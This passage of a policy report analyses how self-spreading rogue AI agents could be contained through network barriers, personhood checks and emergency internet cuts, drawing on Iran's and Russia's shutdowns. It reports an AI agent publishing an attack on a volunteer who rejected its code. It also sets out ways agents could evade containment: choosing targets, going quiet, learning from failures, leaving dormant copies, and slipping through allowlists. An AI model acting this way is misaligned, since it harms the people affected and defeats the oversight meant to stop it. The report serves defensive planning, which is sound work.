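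Barriers inside a network have to be nearly complete too. In *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004) proposed dividing a company's network into small cells and automatically cutting off any machine that seemed to be looking for others to infect. Their method could stop such a machine after fewer than ten attempts. But a single infected machine not covered by the system could scan a network of 65,536 addresses in under two hours, at just ten addresses a second. They wanted the protection built into network hardware, where the worm couldn't reach it.

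### Agents that choose, wait and learn

The classic models assume that a worm picks its targets at random. Weaver and colleagues showed how much this assumption matters, using the example of a company with 256 vulnerable machines among 65,536 addresses and a defence that ignores anything slower than one attempt per second. The number of infected machines would double every 8.5 minutes if the worm aimed half of its attempts at the company's own addresses, and about every four minutes if it aimed all of them there. If the threshold were one attempt per minute, the doubling times would be 8.5 hours and 4 hours.

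An agent can choose its targets far more carefully. It might read a list of servers on one machine and go straight to the most useful one. In the model, each machine has the same small chance ε of crossing a wall, but an agent that searched for the weakest link would raise its own chance, so one copy in the right place could matter more than a thousand elsewhere. An agent that chose well would also make fewer of the failed connections that defences against scanning worms rely on.

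An agent that waits is harder to find. Slammer was easy to notice because it never stopped sending traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* estimates that if the worm had spread for only ten minutes and then gone quiet, defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. A quiet agent also stays on a machine for longer, and if nobody removes it for a year, R can exceed 1 even if it spreads to very few machines a week.

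Agents can also learn from failed attempts, whereas the models usually treat each attempt as independent. To use invented numbers, if every attempt to cross a wall has a 0.1% chance of success, it takes about 693 attempts to reach an even chance of getting through at least once. If each failure teaches the agents enough to raise the chance by another 0.1 percentage points, it takes only 37. In the Guan study, the copies shared any passwords they found and divided the targets among themselves, so one success could make the next infections easier.

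Some machines withstood repeated attacks. The worm succeeded in 44% of attempts, so three independent attempts per machine would have taken over more than 80% of them if all had been equally difficult. A week of retrying took over only 70%. The remaining machines were evidently harder for the worm's model, and repeating similar attempts helped less than this calculation predicts.

Growth may also be slower than exponential, which would make walls more valuable. The Guan worm spread at a roughly constant rate at first and then slowed, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* found roughly linear growth in its simulations. In the example above with 3.3 new infections a day, which was the worm's average over its first five days, a tenfold tighter wall more than triples the delay. But the worm's network had only 33 machines, so the copies soon began to run out of easy targets. On the open internet, with millions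 of targets, more copies would probably mean faster growth for much longer.

The models are therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how many days a boundary will hold. They support removing links, protecting hubs and reacting quickly. But a calculated delay of 33 days may be much shorter in practice if an agent is actively looking for a way in. Removing a link is safer than relying on such a delay, because an agent can't improve its chances of using a link that doesn't exist.

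### What human verification changes

A personhood check can lower R when a rogue agent spreads through accounts and posts. Suppose forum members use agents to read posts, each malicious post reaches 2,000 agents, and one in ten follows its instructions and tries to repost it. If every infected agent can post once, R is 200. If the forum's personhood check leaves only 1% of infected agents with an account they can post from, R falls to 2, which is still enough for an outbreak. If the forum also shows each post to only 50 agents, R falls to 0.05.

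Verifying accounts works less well when agents use their owners' accounts, since an infected agent may already have a verified account to post from. On a forum that allows such agents, limiting how many of them read each post may matter more than checking who wrote it.

A personhood check makes little difference to spread between machines, because worms such as Code Red and Slammer need no accounts. Adding one to a company's website would leave both r and ε almost unchanged.

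Checking that a live person is present could help where people cross a boundary by logging in, as the water utility's engineers do. The utility could require this proof before each remote session. If a third of all crossings used stolen logins and the check stopped every one of them, ε would fall by a third. In the earlier example, that would raise the median time to the first crossing from 33 to 36 days.

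Sign-up checks at cloud companies might have a larger effect on agents that rent their computing power, because the checks would slow the growth of the outbreak itself. If they halved its growth rate, the median would rise to 56 days. An agent that used stolen machines would keep spreading at the same rate.

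## Cutting networks apart in an emergency

A permanent barrier burdens its users every day, even when no agent is loose. An emergency cut avoids most of that burden until someone makes the cut, but it depends on someone having the power to act, acting before the agent has spread too far, and knowing when it is safe to reconnect.

### What could be cut, and by whom

| Target | Who can cut it | Likely speed | What an agent could still use |
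|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Its owner | Minutes, if staff are ready | Copies elsewhere |
| A cloud or internet provider | The company, perhaps on a government's orders | Minutes to hours | Other providers |
| A country's foreign links | The government, if it controls the gateways | About two hours in Iran | Everything inside the country |
| The naming system, worldwide | 12 organisations acting together | About a day to take effect | Numerical addresses |
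| Routing, worldwide | Most of the big backbone companies | Fast, if they all agreed | Private links and smaller networks |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Slow | Satellites, private links, connections within countries |

A government's power to cut its country off from the global internet depends on how the network is built. Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through two gateways, and a state company runs the larger one, as Aceto, Persico and Pescapè explain in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). In the United States, many private companies have their own links to foreign networks. A 1934 law lets the president close communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but lawyers disagree about how it applies to the internet.

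In a RAND paper, Vermeer examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that threatened humanity or the survival of the American government. The internet consists of many separate networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change.

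A capable agent could get around a shutdown of the naming system, which translates names such as a website's into numerical addresses, by using the numbers directly. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem". It looks easier to shut down because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, but other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.

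Physical disconnection would be the most thorough method and the hardest to carry out. The world has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. This would slow a rogue AI but not stop it, because many private links and satellites would remain.

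The paper also considers two alternatives to a shutdown. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would protect many computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack. The other is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer considers these more promising but highly speculative, since a tool strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control.

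Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on coordinating their plans in advance. This conclusion applies to a very capable AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer deliberately leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be more useful against the agents seen so far.

### Accidents, adversaries and the risk of reconnecting

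Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and adversaries require different ways of cutting networks apart. In an accident, AI systems might interact faster than people can follow, as automated traders did in the flash crash of 2010. A circuit breaker would separate the systems automatically when some measurement left its safe range, and operators could reset it quickly. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have circuit breakers. An AI that deliberately resisted control would adapt to a circuit breaker, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps against an adversary. Officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

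Both kinds of response fall into three classes of severity. Class 0 measures affect at most about one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or dividing a national network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown, which can include electricity and would itself be a catastrophe. Automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm.

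Gruetzemacher suggests escalating to the next class of measures once an incident has done about as much damage as those measures would do. This keeps the response proportionate, but it could be too slow for an agent that is still spreading. If an outbreak doubles every five days, most of its damage is still to come, so officials should compare the damage a cut would do with the damage they expect from the outbreak, rather than with the damage so far.

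The paper's central warning is that reconnecting too early "resets the clock" to roughly where it was before, because a cut stops an agent from spreading or coordinating but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent runs on 10,000 machines and doubles every five days while the network is up. If the authorities disconnect everything for a week and clean no machines, the cut only delays the outbreak by a week. If they clean 99% of the machines during that week, the agent is left on 100 and needs about 33 days after reconnection to get back to 10,000.

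Removing an adversary completely could be very hard. Gruetzemacher imagines one that leaves dormant copies of itself on household devices, and the copies restart when the news shows that connections are returning. Replacing the computers and network equipment would almost certainly remove it, but hardly any government would pay for that. A cheaper precaution is to restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. The people doing this work would also have to coordinate without the internet.

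### Deciding before anyone knows who is attacking

Officials may have to choose a response before they know that an AI is responsible. Smith and colleagues explored this problem in four exercises, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it.

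The players' choices depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Preparing to confront China would have made that cooperation very difficult. The players did not learn that the attackers were uncontrolled agents until the second half of the exercise, set a week later.

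The players did identify some steps that made sense whoever was attacking, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. This suggests that small cuts can go ahead before anyone has identified the attacker, but a large international one probably can't. The players also doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable equipment on a wide scale, and they didn't know what to unplug first. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of whether a cut would work, because the script had the agents spread worldwide whatever the players did.

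### What China, Russia and Iran have managed to cut

Governments built today's national partitions to control people, not in response to a rogue agent. These partitions are still the best evidence of what a state can do to its own network.

China mostly filters traffic instead of cutting it. Equipment at the border blocks chosen foreign sites and services, but most business traffic gets through, and many people use virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the blocks. But China did cut off Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, for about ten months from July 2009. In August 2025, the filter blocked nearly all ordinary encrypted web connections across the border for 74 minutes, and the government gave no explanation.

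Russia passed a law in 2019 that lets the state take central control of routing and requires providers to install state filtering equipment. Officials called the first disconnection tests that December a success but published no traffic figures. In a test in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services for about a day, and many VPNs failed too. Since May 2025 the authorities have often cut mobile internet, usually citing Ukrainian drones. They later introduced an allowlist of services that keep working during these cuts, such as government sites, online shops and a state-backed messenger. Fixed-line internet mostly kept working. Top10VPN, a VPN review company, estimated that Russia's shutdowns in 2025 cost about $12 billion.

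Iran has gone the furthest in cutting its network off from the rest of the world. During its war with Israel in June 2025, it reduced international traffic by about 90% and said it was protecting itself from cyberattacks. On 8 January 2026, amid protests, traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had nearly stopped by 18:45. At first the government also cut landlines and the domestic network, according to Aceto and colleagues, and the Internet Society noted that the main local news agencies' websites became unreachable. After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, Iran cut itself off from the outside world again but kept its domestic network running. Cloudflare (2026) reports that traffic stayed well below 1% of its earlier level until 26 May, when it recovered to 40% of the year's peak. The monitoring group NetBlocks calls this the longest nationwide outage on record (SBS, 2026).

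| Partition | Traffic lost | What got through | What stayed up | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's border filter | Chosen foreign services | Most business traffic; VPNs | Domestic services | No reliable figure |
| Russia's mobile cuts, 2025 | Mobile data in the affected areas | Approved services | Fixed lines | About $12 billion |
| Iran, June 2025 | About 90% of international traffic | Approved services; some VPNs | Some domestic services | $215 million for all of 2025 |
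| Iran, January 2026 | Nearly all | About 3% of the usual response to outside probes | Very little at first | Over $780 million |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Over 99% | Core infrastructure; approved users | Domestic network | About $3.5 billion |

The cost estimates for Iran are similar but rough. The first two come from Simon Migliano, an internet privacy researcher quoted by WFMD, an American radio station. The last is based on a loss of $40 million a day for 87 days. ASL19 (2026) explains that the daily figure is the digital economy's 4% share of Iran's daily output of about $1 billion. This calculation counts all digital business output as lost and includes no losses for other businesses. RFE/RL reports that an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect damage at $70 million to $80 million.

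Outsiders found it hard to tell how complete Iran's internet shutdown was. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that Iran kept announcing its routes to the world while its gateway silently discarded the traffic. Anyone who watched only the routes would have thought the country was connected. After each shutdown, the number of Iranian machines that appeared in internet scans rose to about 3.6 times its normal level, mainly because equipment at the gateway was sending false replies. If several governments agreed to disconnect their countries to contain an agent, they would have trouble checking that the others had done so.

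### Software that is already inside

Iran showed that a state with a central gateway can cut almost all its foreign traffic in just over two hours and keep it cut for three months. A shutdown at that speed would be too slow to contain a worm like Slammer, but fast enough for agents whose numbers take days to double. Agents in Iran that relied on a model hosted abroad would mostly have stopped working.

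Agents that didn't need the global internet could have kept running. After a national cut, a worm carrying its own model could keep spreading inside the country as long as the domestic network worked. A country that copes well without the global internet also has more resources for an agent to use. An analyst told DW that Iran lacks the strong domestic search engines, cloud systems and social networks that China has. China also makes some of the best open-weight models, so an agent confined there would have both services and models to use.

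Measures that frustrate people may barely affect software. Connections in Iran became unreliable in the first days of January, before the full shutdown. By 4 January, web traffic to Cloudflare that was probably from humans had fallen to about 35% of its peak, and the share from bots had risen. Aceto and colleagues suggest that people gave up on bad connections while automated programs kept trying.

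The little traffic that got through also matters more when the threat is software. If a country normally exchanged a trillion bits a second with the rest of the world, 1% of that could transfer the largest model in the Palisade tests in about a minute and a half. An agent would first need to reach a machine that still had a connection. In Iran, parts of the mobile network, the state backbone and several hosting companies stayed connected. Some networks that appeared to survive were never behind the gateway, because their traffic entered through other countries. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity recovered to over three-quarters of its normal level by the end of the second shutdown, although the data don't show whether ordinary households could reach their wallets.

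Allowlists create further openings. The one Iran used after the January shutdown included ChatGPT and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so an agent would have had access to both a model and a source of software. On 14 April Iran introduced "Internet Pro", which gives approved businesses and officials unfiltered access. Internet Policy Review's *The price of access* describes shadow markets in access alongside the official ones. An agent could use such a connection if the connection's owner let it, or if it took over the owner's computer.

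### Whether to have a switch ready

The harm from a false alarm depends on how much of the network it disconnects. Suppose 500 data centres each had a breaker that tripped by mistake once every 1,000 days on average. One of the breakers would trip about every two days, which providers could probably handle by moving work elsewhere. A national breaker with the same error rate would disconnect the whole country about once every three years.

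A national cut would be expensive even for a day. American output is roughly $85 billion a day, so a 4% loss, as in the Iranian estimate, would exceed $3 billion. If the alarm had a one in ten chance of being real, the cut would have to prevent over $30 billion in damage to be worthwhile, about three times what NotPetya caused.

Financial losses also don't measure the harm to people who depend on the network in an emergency. In July 2022 a faulty update disconnected Rogers, a Canadian provider with more than 12 million customers, for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country and some people couldn't reach emergency services. Rogers' engineers had trouble coordinating the repair because they relied on the same network. Partial blocking can also cause unintended failures. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* warns that blocking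 VPNs and secure connections can disrupt corporate payments, email and extra login checks. An allowlist could keep hospitals and banks online, but it would also keep any agent in their systems online.

Someone could also misuse the switch. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if anyone tampers with them, so that an agent can't disable one and stay online. The same rule would let a hacker cause an outage by tampering with a breaker. Misuse by governments is a more familiar danger. Iran's January shutdown hid the suppression of protests in which thousands of people died. A government that claimed to be fighting a rogue agent would be hard to contradict, especially if the evidence was secret and journalists were offline. The restrictions may also outlast the emergency. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by the Georgia Tech monitoring project IODA, predicts that this will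 happen in Iran.

The case for preparing anyway is that a government without a plan might improvise a much larger cut than it needs. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be more willing to act in time if supplies of food, medicine and electricity can survive the cut. This is a strong argument for switches at data centres and cloud companies, where mistakes do less damage and the owner already has the power to disconnect, but a weaker one for a national switch. Iran's second shutdown was more selective than its first and kept more services running, but it lasted more than four times as long.

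## What human-only spaces do to the open internet

Human-only spaces have drawbacks even for people who never encounter a rogue agent, including the loss of shared freedoms. On the open internet, anyone can read a page, link to it, archive it or build a search engine that indexes it. People can also speak anonymously. These freedoms are a commons, a resource that many people share and no single owner controls.

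Automated visitors to the open internet can use up server capacity and the time of the volunteers who write, check and moderate pages. Reading doesn't use up the pages themselves, the way grazing depletes a shared pasture or fishing depletes a fishery. Ideally, access restrictions would protect the servers and volunteers while leaving the pages open.

### People who could not enrol

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the latest World Bank estimate, reported by the United Nations trade initiative eTrade for all. The number was 850 million in 2021. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) notes that women are disproportionately affected. Many more people have papers but can't use them online. ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* puts the number without a digital ID for remote transactions at 2.9 billion.

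The 800 million people worldwide who lack legal identity might find gates based on official documents closed to them when they first come online. Fewer would lose access they already have, because many are children whose births nobody registered, as Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* points out, and many others have no internet connection. Adler and colleagues also suggest that a credential that was easier to get than a state's digital ID could open services that now exclude these people.

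Refugees might enrol but lose access later. If a refugee's credential depends on a passport, renewing the passport may require visiting the embassy of the government they fled. Adler and colleagues want issuers to test their fallback procedures for such cases, and add that the fear of losing access can itself be a burden.

Biometric checks don't require documents, but they don't work for everyone. People with aniridia are missing most or all of the iris. The condition is usually estimated to affect between one in 40,000 and one in 100,000 people, or 80,000 to 200,000 worldwide. Fingerprints fail more often, because age and manual work wear them down. In 2018 the agency that runs India's Aadhaar system told the Supreme Court that 12% of identity checks for government services failed. Many of those people presumably got through on another attempt. But when the state of Jharkhand tightened biometric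 checks for food rations, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found no average reduction in corruption and a 10% loss of benefits among people who had not registered an ID beforehand.

Human-only spaces can exclude disabled people who rely on software assistants. A personhood credential doesn't depend on how its holder uses a computer, so a screen reader is no obstacle in itself. But a site that also checks whether clicks look human may mistake someone who uses dictation or a head-operated pointer for a machine. A forum that bans agents would also exclude a member who can't use the site without one. The forum could make an exception, but the member would have to disclose a disability to get it.

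### Anonymity when many sites ask for proof

In *Preserving Trust and Freedom in the Age of AI*, Bailey (2024) describes personhood credentials as optional for both users and platforms. It may be hard to keep them optional, because each person who verifies gives readers more reason to distrust those who don't. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts from people and 1,000 from agents posing as people. If nobody attaches proof of personhood, a post has an even chance of coming from a person. If people attach proof to half of their posts, only a third of the unproven posts come from people, and if they attach it to 90%, the share falls to about 9%.

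Adler and colleagues describe the same mechanism for AI agents and see it as an advantage, because an agent that won't show whom it works for invites suspicion. For people it is a disadvantage, because, as the paper acknowledges, readers might discount unverified speech or even label it disinformation.

The cryptography also protects anonymity only partially. Ana's tag on one site can't be linked to her tag on another, but if a forum allows one account per person, everything she posts there carries the same pseudonym. People now often open a throwaway account to ask about an illness or report an employer. Without that option, Ana's medical question would appear under the same pseudonym as years of remarks about her town and her job, and a patient reader might work out who she is.

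A forum could include the month in the formula for the tag, so Ana gets a new pseudonym every month. But a banned user would also get a new one, and anyone who kept their old accounts would have 12 accounts after a year.

Ana is also at risk if somebody seizes her phone. Police who forced her to unlock it could make it recompute her forum tag, then compare the result with the forum's records. The forum could prevent this by deleting the tags after sign-up, but then it could no longer enforce its limit.

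Even perfect cryptography wouldn't reassure everyone, because few people can check it. From 2007, South Korea made users of large websites verify their real identity before posting. Hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one web company in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule the next year. The court found no clear reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. A personhood credential would have given those hackers far less to steal, but someone about to criticise a government may not trust that it protects their anonymity.

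### The power to issue and to refuse

An issuer can exclude Ana by refusing to renew her credential when it expires, even if it doesn't know which key is hers. Short credential lifetimes give it frequent chances to do so.

Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could suppress credible dissent by restricting access to credentials. An issuer might also decide which websites may use its credentials, much as private companies must apply for permission to identify people through Aadhaar. It might secretly create credentials for its own use, and outsiders would struggle to tell them from real ones.

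Websites would gain power over their users too. Someone a forum bans by mistake can usually open another account, but a strict rule of one account per person would prevent that. If a forum with 100 million members wrongly banned one in 10,000 each year, it would shut out 10,000 innocent people. Strict enforcement makes bans effective against agents, but it also makes a proper appeals process more important.

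### What regulators have decided about World

World is the main example of a private issuer with global ambitions, and data-protection authorities have repeatedly restricted it. The most common objection is that it pays people for their scans. In Kenya, World scanned over 300,000 people and gave each one cryptocurrency worth 7,000 shillings, according to the law firm Michalsons. The High Court held that consent obtained this way was invalid. Techpoint Africa reports that Kenya's data commissioner later confirmed the deletion of the scans. Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data* describes a narrower order in Brazil, which prohibited the payments because they might sway vulnerable people.

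| Place | Decision | Main grounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Temporary halt, 2024 | Complaints about minors' data and uninformed consent | Court upheld the halt |
| Germany (Bavaria) | Orders, December 2024 | Insecure storage, no valid consent, no adequate right to erasure | Deletion and new consent rules, mostly once the decision is definitive |
| Brazil | Order, January 2025 | Payment may influence consent | Ban on payment for scans |
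| Kenya | High Court ruling, May 2025 | Paid consent, no impact assessment | Collection halted, data deleted |
| Philippines | Cease-and-desist order, October 2025 | Undue influence, poor information, excessive collection | Processing ordered to stop; company planned to seek reconsideration |
| Thailand | Order, November 2025 | Insufficient consent | Scanning halted, deletion ordered; court challenge planned |
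| Spain | Warning, February 2026 | Possible breaches in a planned relaunch | Relaunch postponed |
| Colombia | Final order, June 2026 | Paid consent, unclear purposes, inadequate security | Permanent closure and deletion; no further appeal |

JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024) and MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) cover the two Spanish decisions. For the Philippines, BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* gives the regulator's reasons, and the Daily Tribune (2025) quotes a local operator who replied that the company doesn't store, sell or buy biometric data.

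World can fix the payment problem by ending the payments. It told Spain's regulator in January 2026 that it would try offering services and subscriptions there instead of tokens. The uniqueness check is harder to change. World argues that its iris codes aren't personal data because they carry no name, and that splitting them into fragments prevents anyone from identifying a user. Moss (2026) reports in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* that Colombia's regulator rejected the second argument. In the regulator's view, data aren't anonymous if the system can still single somebody out, which a uniqueness check has to do.

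The Spanish regulator, AEPD (2026), raised a similar concern in a warning about possible breaches, though it did not find that any had occurred. It distinguished a biometric check that stays on one person's device from a search across many people, which needs a much stronger justification. It also said the company must consider whether a method without biometrics would work as well. Government documents might work for people who have them.

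The German case shows that privacy law conflicts directly with the limit of one credential per person. Bavaria's regulator, BayLDA (2025), reprimanded World for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024, and ordered it to let users have their data erased. World had objected that a system based on consent and erasure would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. That concern is reasonable, because someone who erases their record can enrol again as a new person and escape any old bans. But the regulator also has a point, since without erasure nobody could ever withdraw their iris data. A waiting period before re-enrolment would slow abuse without removing the right to erasure.

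Deletion orders create the same gap on a larger scale. In *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, Smalley (2025) reports 1.2 million Thai scans. That equals about 7% of the people World had enrolled worldwide by April 2026. Erasing every trace of the scans would leave World unable to recognise those people if they enrolled again elsewhere. Biometric Update reports that Thai investigators also found signs of a scheme that paid people to be scanned for accounts others would use, so some of the deleted records may have been weak evidence that a real person was behind an account.

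### A web that is already closing

The open internet is becoming less open even without personhood checks. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which serves about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and launched a trial in which crawler operators pay for each page. By November 2026 its customers could also choose to block agents only on pages with advertisements, according to Rijo. Publishers' reason is understandable, since an agent that reads an article for its user may not give the publisher a visit or an advertising view.

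Blocks aimed at AI companies also keep out libraries. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies were collecting Reddit posts from the archive. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, found 241 news sites in nine countries that told at least one of the archive's crawlers to stay away. One company owned most of them, so this is not yet a general practice among news publishers. But a page that nobody archives can change or disappear without leaving a public record.

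Researchers are also losing access. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers need such data to measure how many accounts on a platform are fake, so shutting them out makes it harder to tell whether the platform needs stricter access controls.

Identity checks have spread mainly through laws to protect children. Britain began enforcing age checks for pornography and some other harmful material in July 2025. Australia barred under-16s from major social media platforms that December, and the platforms soon removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Türkiye will bar under-15s and require age tokens from e-Devlet, the state's online portal, according to *Türkiye’s age assurance law sets minimum age of 15* (McConvey, 2026). *EU age assurance debate intensifies as Macron seeks bloc-wide social media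 law* (McConvey, 2026) describes French pressure for a common European rule.

Enforcement can target internet infrastructure as well as websites. *Texas targets internet infrastructure to enforce age assurance law* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a Texas court ordered Verisign, which runs the .com registry, to suspend a pornography site's domain. Such a suspension would also prevent adults outside Texas from reaching the site by its domain name.

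To keep children out, a site has to check or estimate the age of adults as well, which can create records worth stealing. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Spain's data protection regulator has fined Yoti, which provides identity and age checks, €950,000 over its handling of biometric and other data, according to Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations*.

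Age checks do little against rogue agents, because one adult could use the same proof to open hundreds of accounts unless the token also limits their number. A country with age checks could therefore suffer much of the privacy loss of a human-only internet and get almost none of the protection. This also supports the case for personhood credentials. Adler and colleagues fear that institutions without a private way to check that users are human will fall back on checks that tie people's legal identities to everything they do online.

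### What happens without fences

An open space can still be lost if machines overwhelm it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive requests. People tend to read the same popular articles, which Wikimedia can serve from nearby copies with fewer resources, whereas crawlers also collect obscure pages from its central servers.

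Smaller projects have less capacity to spare. In March 2025 GNOME, the free Linux desktop project, put a computational puzzle in front of its code site. Only about 3% of the roughly 81,000 requests made over two and a half hours passed. Most of the rest probably came from crawlers, though some may have come from people with unusual browsers. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting service SourceHut, said he was spending 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week dealing with aggressive AI crawlers, which left less time for the service itself.

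Machine-written submissions use up volunteers' time in another way. The project behind curl, a data-transfer tool used in billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. The share of genuine reports fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, largely because people were submitting plausible nonsense from AI models. The project ended the payments in January 2026. Yet in autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers had sent it a list of possible faults found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes.

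A human-only rule would have handled both cases badly. The people who sent the worthless reports could have passed a personhood check, and a ban on machine-written work might have kept out the useful list. It would have been better to limit each person to one unresolved report at a time, which a personhood credential could help enforce.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent because the project required a human to be responsible for such work. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character. A thousand such posts, each seemingly by a different author, could drive a volunteer out of a project.

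Forums can lose their members' trust before anyone notices an attack. In 2025 moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there over several months. Some accounts posed as people with traumatic experiences. Reddit's chief executive soon announced plans to use outside services to check that some users were human. Digg, a site where users vote on links, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed again two months later. Its chief executive said bots had made the votes impossible to trust, though the site also struggled to compete with established rivals.

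The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave a general reason to expect this kind of decay. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. The first of her eight principles for lasting commons is that both the resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries. People have little reason to maintain something if strangers can take the benefit. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás later reviewed 91 studies and found good support for her principles, although some of those studies described firm boundaries as too rigid.

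Her work supports only certain kinds of restrictions. In Törbel, a Swiss village she studied, a rule from 1517 let citizens send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The rule protected the grass, which cows could exhaust. The equivalent on Wikipedia would be a limit on expensive downloads or on demands for editors' attention, because reading doesn't use up the articles.

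Ostrom also found that the people who live under the rules usually help make them. Matplotlib's rule came from the volunteers who had to review the code. A worldwide issuer or a national age law gives a forum's members much less say. Wikipedia faced this problem in Britain, where the Online Safety Act requires sites in its strictest category to offer identity verification and let users filter out unverified users. The Wikimedia Foundation argued that these duties could endanger its volunteers and disrupt editing. The High Court dismissed its challenge in August 2025, but warned that the ruling did not permit rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia.

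### Comparing the designs

Most of these losses depend on what a site puts behind the gate and how many gates people can use.

| Design | What it splits apart | Loss it avoids | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global credential | People who can enrol from those who can't | Separate enrolment for each group of sites | Little against mass accounts, but one issuer's failure affects every site |
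| Many interchangeable issuers | Users by issuer, if sites treat issuers differently | Dependence on one company, document or body part | The strict limit of one account per person |
| Checks only for posting or voting | Speakers or voters from readers | Closed pages, broken links and lost archives | Control over crawlers and over what agents read |
| Rate limits without identity | Heavy users from light ones | Enrolment and most threats to anonymity | A reliable limit on one party with many addresses |

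A single global credential limits false accounts the most, but its mistakes are the hardest for users to get around. If World were the only accepted issuer, Colombians who had not already enrolled would have to travel abroad to join a forum.

With several issuers, someone whose iris won't scan can use a passport, and someone without a passport can use a local charity. Attackers can also choose, and will use whichever issuer is cheapest to fool. A site can accept only a few new accounts a day from the weakest issuer, but this also makes honest people who depend on that issuer wait. The site should also not publish which issuer a member used. If a charity had enrolled 5,000 refugees, labeling an anonymous post with the charity's name would show that its author was one of them.

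Checking credentials only when people post or vote seems the best compromise for most public sites. People without a credential can still read and link to everything, and archives can save it. The site could also let unverified people post but hold their first few contributions for review. Checks matter more for votes than for posts, because readers can judge an anonymous bug report on its merits but can't tell a false vote from a genuine one.

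Sites that let anyone read them still have to handle the load from crawlers, but a rate limit can reduce it without identifying visitors. GNOME used a program called Anubis, which makes a visitor's computer do a small calculation before it receives the page. If each calculation took two seconds, a crawler that had to repeat it for a million pages would need about 556 processor hours, which would cost only $28 at five cents an hour. The puzzle works mainly against careless crawlers, and in August 2025 the code-hosting service Codeberg reported that some crawlers could now solve it. It also slows down people with old phones.

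Wikipedia limits editing without identifying anyone. On many disputed pages, only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits can make changes. This protects the pages from large numbers of new accounts, and no credential issuer can lock an editor out. An agent could eventually qualify with many accounts, but it would have to make thousands of edits that other editors could see, and Wikipedia would benefit if those edits were good.
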